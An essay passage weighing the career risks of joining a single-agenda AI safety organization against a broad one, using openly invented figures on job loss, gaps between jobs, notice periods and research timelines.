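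Projects compete for people as well as money. Suppose twelve researchers propose five projects that need three people each. At least one project can't start, and it will probably be the one with the least persuasive advocate. Shah would presumably reply that letting researchers choose projects combines the views of many people on the team. If nobody wants to join a project, that is some evidence against it. But a theory that takes years to explain will also struggle to attract colleagues, even if it is right.

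Groups with more varied research probably need more management. In *Head of Engineering (Research)*, FAR.AI looks for someone to spend 90% of their time on management as it grows from three pods to five and from 15 technical staff to 30. The midpoint of the $200,000 to $350,000 salary range would employ almost two researchers at $150,000. UK AISI's *Research Manager* (2025) offers £105,000 to £115,000 for a similar job in its alignment research. Size explains some of this demand. MATS's interviewees began to feel a strong need for amplifiers once their organizations had around 20 staff. A single-agenda group of 30 would need managers too, though they would have only one subject to understand.

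Specialists in a broad organization have fewer close colleagues. With 15 people in three pods, the average FAR.AI researcher would have four colleagues in her pod. With 30 people in five pods, she would have five. At a single-agenda organization of 30, she would have 29 people to ask about a difficult result. Outside collaborators can partly make up for this. In the year before Shah's post, about ten members of his team supervised around 50 outside researchers, who produced about 25 papers. FAR.AI lets its research leads direct grants to people elsewhere who would extend their agenda.

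### Mixed designs

Some organizations with broad research agendas recruit for specific teams. FAR.AI's research lead advertisement describes five possible pods separately, including one that would use interpretability for practical problems such as detecting deception and another that would study how AI persuades people. UK AISI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, with a deadline in June 2026, recruited for a single team that works on model transparency. An applicant can join a team whose work she believes in and still be part of a larger organization if that work ends.

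DeepMind similarly described its Alignment Team and its Scalable Alignment Team separately in an older post. The current AGI Safety and Alignment Team grew out of both. People who joined either team for its particular aim later ended up on a team with a broader aim, but they still had the same employer.

A group can also give the work an end date. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, advertised a fixed-term job in September 2026 on using AI to protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. This work is in a neighbouring field, not AI safety as defined here, but the contract works the same way. The recruit knows from the start that the job will end and can plan for it. However, the job may end just when the research is going well, and a good candidate may prefer a permanent job elsewhere.

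An organization could instead keep the job permanent and set an end date for the research agenda. Shah's 2025 post came close to this. It listed six results he hoped the team would achieve by the end of the year, and he expected it to achieve four or five. He did not say the team would drop whatever it failed to finish, but a list like this gives a team a natural time to discuss what to do next without anyone having to announce a failure.

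When MIRI gave up on its main programme in 2020, it considered becoming "a home to diverse research approaches". It was less sure than before which approach would work, and it hoped that researchers on different projects would learn from one another. But its leaders were also pessimistic about most of the alternatives, so they would have had to keep funding research that they expected to fail. In 2024, they were unwilling to do that even for their own Agent Foundations team.

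FAR.AI's "Bring Your Own Agenda" option has a milder version of this problem, because a panel decides whose agenda is good enough. An organization that wants real variety could let any one of several people approve a project.

### Does breadth protect staff?

Working for a broad employer doesn't make it any less likely that a researcher's own agenda will end. Suppose 30 people work on five agendas, six on each, and every agenda has an independent 20% chance of ending in a given year. On average, six people a year lose their agenda, the same as at a single-agenda organization of 30 with the same risk. In about two years out of three, at least one of the five agendas ends. If only one ends, the other four teams would have to grow by a quarter to take in all six people.

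A researcher whose agenda ends can stay only if those teams have a suitable job. The table assumes that a broad employer can find one for 90% of interpretability researchers but only 25% of theorists, and that a single-agenda organization lets everyone go. The last row accounts for the fact that leaders may be more willing to end one of five agendas than their only one.

| Employer | Chance that the agenda ends | Interpretability researcher loses her job | Theorist loses her job |
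|---|---|---|---|
| Single-agenda | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Broad | 20% | 2% | 15% |
| Broad, and quicker to end agendas | 30% | 3% | 22.5% |

On these invented figures, working for an employer with several agendas protects the interpretability researcher very well but helps the theorist little. The theorist is slightly worse off if that employer ends agendas more readily.

Real employers also hire from a narrower range of researchers than they appear to. Google DeepMind expects its researchers to be fairly skilled engineers, and FAR.AI warns that its research lead role won't suit people who put intellectual elegance above impact. All five of the pods FAR.AI describes do experimental work. Someone who can move between pods has a lot of protection if one agenda fails, but an agent foundations researcher would have trouble getting hired.

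FAR.AI's 2023 list of subjects included training models from feedback written in ordinary language, but its later lists do not. Robustness has stayed on every list, and FAR.AI has since added deception. FAR.AI has not published what happened to the people who worked on language feedback, so it is unclear whether the pods moved them to new projects as intended.

Reassigning people can also become harder as a team takes on regular duties. Google DeepMind's safety team still aims to hire excellent people and adapt to them, but it said in 2026 that its ongoing responsibilities had made it less flexible than before. Those responsibilities may make some jobs safer, since a company can't easily stop monitoring its models, but they also leave fewer positions for people who want to switch subjects.

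A broad employer can also close a team, as OpenAI did with Superalignment, and a researcher it doesn't keep may face the same stigma as someone selected for a layoff. If it reassigns four of the team's six members, other employers may wonder why it let the remaining two go. Those two may have been theorists in an organization that needed engineers, but they will have to explain that in interviews.

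## How should a researcher weigh an offer from a single-agenda organization?

A researcher with offers from a single-agenda organization and a broad employer can start by estimating how long she would be out of work under each. Suppose she looks three years ahead, and each year there is a 25% chance that the agenda ends and she loses her job. The chance that she loses it within three years is 1 − 0.75³, or 58%. If she would then need six months to find another research job, she should expect to spend about 3.5 months out of work.

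Suppose the broad employer has a 10% chance of letting her go each year, and she would need only two months to find another job because she had worked on several subjects. Over three years, she has a 27% chance of being let go and an expected loss of 0.5 months of work. To make up for its larger expected loss, the single-agenda job has to be about 9% more valuable per month worked, or about 22% more valuable if finding another job after it would take twelve months instead of six.

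These numbers are invented because nobody has counted how often AI safety agendas end, so the table changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Expected months lost at the single-agenda organization | Extra value needed per month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 9% |
| Its gap is three months | 1.7 | 3% |
| Its gap is twelve months | 6.9 | 22% |
| Its yearly risk is 12.5% | 2.0 | 4% |
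| Its yearly risk is 40% | 4.7 | 13% |
| The broad employer's gap is also six months | 3.5 | 6% |

Most of these percentages are small compared with ordinary disagreements about research. If success would be worth the same for two agendas, someone who gives one a 12% chance of making AI safer and the other a 10% chance considers the first 20% more valuable. A researcher who clearly prefers the organization's agenda should therefore usually take the job, as long as she can afford the gap.

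A researcher should discount her own preference for a single-agenda organization a little, because a clear mission mostly attracts people who are already optimistic about it. Suppose she thinks the job is 12% more valuable than one at a broad employer, while equally well-informed people who turned it down see no difference. If she averages her estimate with theirs, the job's advantage falls to 6%, and she should choose the broad employer.

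### What the comparison leaves out

The 9% applies to every month she works, including months in her next job. If the extra value stops when the agenda ends, she needs about 11% extra while the agenda lasts, assuming that agendas end only at the end of a year. If her next job is also 30% less valuable than the broad job because some of her skills no longer help, she needs about 16%. She needs more than that if the loss of skill lasts beyond the third year.

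The comparison also leaves out money. At a salary of $150,000, her expected loss of pay over three years is about $43,000 at the single-agenda organization and $7,000 at the broad employer, a difference of about $12,000 a year. Four months' severance would reduce the $43,000 to about $14,000, but she would lose just as much research time.

Six months may be too optimistic if the agenda ends for a reason that affects other employers. After FTX collapsed, people at many organizations needed new funding at once. But the comparison is too favorable to the broad employer, because it gives full value to any months she spends reassigned to a project she finds pointless.

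### How the answer depends on the researcher

A new graduate has few agenda-specific skills to lose, so her gap could be short. Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, said in May 2026 that people can move into AI-related operations, communications or policy jobs within a couple of months. If she would accept one of those, the single-agenda job needs to be only about 2% more valuable. If she insists on research, she will compete with many fellowship graduates and could wait much longer.

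What a researcher learns in the job probably matters more to her than the gap. Todd thinks younger people should generally plan for AI that transforms the world in the early 2030s or later, because they have time to become much more useful. He guesses that someone with ten years' experience in government might help 10 or even 100 times as much as a recent graduate.

A first-year university student makes a similar argument with invented numbers in *Planning 80000 hours at the plausible end of the world*. Rushing into research is worth 5 if powerful AI comes soon and 2 if it comes later, while building foundations first is worth 0 if it comes soon and 50 if it comes later. If the two cases are equally likely, building foundations has an expected value of 25, compared with 3.5 for rushing. Rushing becomes the better choice only if the chance that AI comes soon is above about 91%. This threshold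 depends heavily on the 50, and would fall to about 62% if that value were 10.

A first job on one agenda can help a researcher build foundations or lead them to rush, depending on the supervision and how general the daily work is. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Neel Nanda advised people to accept opportunities that seem scary as long as the downside is fairly low. The downside is usually fairly low for a graduate who will have a good supervisor and can publish.

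A mid-career specialist is more likely to face the twelve-month gap, so she may need the 22%. She may also get it easily if the agenda uses her main skill much more fully than the broad employer would, as it did for the theorist in the skill-weights example. She is better placed than a graduate to negotiate notice and publication rights before she signs.

For a researcher whose visa depends on her job, the main danger is having to leave the country, which an average number of lost months doesn't show. Suppose she would have two months to find a new sponsor and a 40% chance of succeeding. Her chance of losing her job and having to leave within three years would then be 35%. If the employer gave her four months' notice, she would have six months to search, and with a 40% chance of success in each two-month period, the risk would fall to about 12%. Four months of severance pay might not help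 her stay. She should have an immigration lawyer check the rules that apply to her before she relies on any employer's account of them.

Savings make the gap between jobs much less harmful, though they don't shorten it and may lengthen it, since a researcher who can pay her rent can turn down a poor job. They help most if she has them when she starts. Suppose she needs $5,000 a month to live and can save $1,000 a month from a modest nonprofit salary. Saving enough for six months would take her two and a half years, and by then there is about an even chance that the agenda will have ended.

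### Questions for the employer

An applicant can replace some of the invented numbers by asking the employer. The best time to ask is after she receives an offer, because the employer has already decided to hire her.

| Question | What a good answer contains |
|---|---|
| What result would make you end the agenda? | A specific test and a date, and an example of a disappointing result that changed the plan |
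| Who decides? | Names, whether a donor can force the decision, and when staff would hear about it |
| How many months of funding do you have? | Money in the bank divided by monthly spending, with pledges listed separately |
| What can I publish? | The default rule, who grants exceptions, and what happens to unpublished work if the agenda ends |
| What notice and severance would I get? | A number of months, written into the contract |
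| Where did former staff go? | How many people left and what they do now, including those who left the field |

An applicant should ask what result would make the organization stop its work. An interpretability group might reasonably answer that it will stop if, by next December, its method is no better than a simple classifier at detecting deception in unfamiliar data. A director who can't imagine any such result probably hasn't thought much about stopping. The applicant should also ask what events elsewhere could end the work. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team said it changed direction partly because more capable models had made it possible to study new questions by experiment.

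A researcher can use simple arithmetic to check what an organization says about its funding. An organization that spends $250,000 a month and has $2 million in the bank can last eight months. If its donors take five months to decide on a grant, it has to apply within three months or risk missing payroll. The organization may still describe itself as "funded through next year" by counting a grant it expects to receive.

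Applicants probably give too little attention to advance notice. In the comparison, halving the yearly risk lowers the extra value needed from 9% to 4%. Four months' notice lowers it to 2%, if the researcher keeps doing useful research during that time and finds a job just as quickly. A director can't promise that an agenda will last but can promise notice. That promise is worth much more in a contract than in an interview, because the next director may not feel bound by a spoken promise.

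Former staff can check most of these answers, and people the employer didn't suggest may be the most informative. The applicant should ask the employer whether anyone signed an agreement that limits what they can say. An admission like Redwood's that jobs aren't secure is more useful than a vague reassurance.

### Protections she controls

Some protections, most obviously publishing, don't depend on the employer, but nearly all of them take time from the main work. If turning internal results into papers that strangers can follow takes an extra month a year, that adds up to three months over the whole period. Transformer reports that the time it takes to write papers is a major deterrent for researchers who think human-level AI is close. Not all of that time is lost, because writing also helps the research when it exposes a gap in an argument or attracts a useful critic.

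She can also keep one transferable skill in use. BlueDot Impact found that AI safety organizations wanted engineers who could turn vague requirements into working systems, even in unfamiliar settings. A theorist who spent half a day a week on programming would use 10% of her time, or 3.6 months over three years. If that cut her gap from twelve months to six, she would save an expected 3.5 months, about as much time as she had spent. The programming would be more worthwhile if she could use it to test her own theory, because it would then also contribute to the agenda.

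Outside collaborators can give her a reference and may hear about jobs before anyone advertises them. Two hours a week on a joint project is 5% of a 40-hour week, or 1.8 months of full-time work over three years. The project may also move more slowly than one inside the organization. A secretive employer might not allow it, so she should find out before she accepts the job.

Together, a month of writing a year, the half-day of programming and the outside project would take 8.4 months, or nearly a quarter of her time, to protect against a loss of 3.5 months in the original comparison. Doing all three just as insurance therefore makes little sense. A researcher at a secretive organization might start with whatever she can get permission to publish, while a well-published theorist would probably gain more from the programming.

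A researcher can build savings without giving up research time, but she may have to ask for a higher salary, and a small organization could have spent that money on research. She could also save by working in industry for a year before joining, but the agenda would then lose a year of her work.

### Do short timelines make this insurance a waste?

In AI safety, "timelines" are estimates of how soon AI will be powerful enough to transform the world. Some researchers think short timelines leave no time to guard against career risk. Others reply that short timelines also make agendas go out of date faster, so a researcher should be ready to move.

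The argument for commitment is that some work would attract hardly anybody if every researcher insisted on good exit options. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (writing as tsvibt) spent about a decade on what he considers the core of the alignment problem. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025), he argues that the most important problems are hard for outsiders to understand, so people who work on them get less funding, fewer positions and fewer collaborators. He expects people who choose these problems to make sacrifices.

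But he doesn't want them to sacrifice more than they have to. He suggests doing some more legible work alongside the hard problem, and advises, "Always leave lines of retreat as much as feasible." He would also rather someone openly decide the sacrifice is too great than take a loosely related job and pretend it addresses the core problem. His advice therefore supports committing to a neglected problem more than committing to one employer's method.

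Trevor Levin makes the argument from timelines in a 2026 essay subtitled *Why you might want to DIAL in to short timelines*. He considers someone who could spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree that would make her 40% more effective each year until 2036. Using Ryan Greenblatt's rough estimates, he assigns 15% of the importance of decisions about AI to the years before 2029, 25% to 2029–32, 20% to 2033–36 and the rest to later years. On those weights, her work up to 2036 scores 63 with the degree (1.4 × 45) and 60 without it.

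Levin then multiplies the value of work before 2029 by three, because fewer people work on the problem now and it is easier to tell which companies and techniques will matter. With that multiplier, starting work immediately wins by 90 to 63. He took the multiplier from a survey about a slightly different question and warns that it could be completely wrong, but starting immediately would win with any multiplier above 1.2.

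Career insurance resembles the degree, because a researcher gives up time now for a later benefit. On Levin's weights, a month of work in 2027 or 2028 is worth about 3.6 months in the following four years, so the half-day of programming seems to use up especially valuable time. But a gap in work in 2028 would also fall in the most valuable period. Short timelines therefore weaken the case for insuring against an agenda ending in 2030, but not against one ending next year.

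Levin's argument also favours some agendas over others. In a footnote, he says that research aimed at longer timelines is less valuable for two reasons: more people will be working on the problem by then, and researchers today have to guess what future AI will be like. Someone who accepts his reasoning should commit to work that can help soon, and would have less reason to join a group whose theory needs fifteen years.

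In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), Vladimir Nesov argues that slow research keeps its value even if timelines are short, because AI systems could take over an unfinished agenda and even partial progress would help people direct them. He thinks this applies especially to agent foundations. One commenter replied that short timelines still cut the value of such work about tenfold, and wondered whether its researchers were looking for a reason to continue. Another thought that AI companies might hire people to supervise large numbers of AI researchers and prefer those with recognizable credentials. If so, a theorist would have reason to publish even if she expects AI to finish her work.

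Shortening timelines have already made some agendas obsolete. AE Studio, a consulting business, used its profits to develop brain-computer interfaces, hoping that they would make people better at solving problems such as alignment. In *The Neglected Approaches Approach*, the company explains that shortening timelines led it to change that plan and work on alignment directly. Even an excellent interface specialist could have found that her employer no longer had time for her work.

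A shortage of people is another argument for mobility. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of the Todd interview, METR has about 30 promising projects but enough staff for only one or two a quarter. At that rate, finishing them all would take about four to eight years. A researcher who could move to METR next month might contribute more to the field than one who is slightly better at her present agenda. Todd gave the figure as a reason to donate, though, so METR may need money to hire people as much as it needs applicants.

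Working on an urgent agenda may make it easier for a researcher to move to other work later. William MacAskill and Mia Taylor argue in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) that work aimed at short timelines builds a research community that could turn to other problems if AI takes longer. They find it plausible that experienced people who can start immediately should focus on short timelines. That advice fits a group running experiments on current models better than one with its own mathematical language.

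Toby Ord recommends planning for a wide range of arrival dates for transformative AI in *Broad Timelines* (2026). He puts the chance that it arrives within five years at about one in five, so a project that needs five years keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He thinks people in the field may be neglecting such projects, including foundational research. But he warns that plans designed around today's companies and technology will fit the world less well as time passes.

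Ord's figure suggests that a researcher considering a five-year agenda should worry more about the employer stopping work on it than about AI arriving too soon. At the invented risk of 25% a year, the organization has only a 24% chance of still working on the agenda after five years. Before joining, she should find out whether she could continue the work elsewhere.
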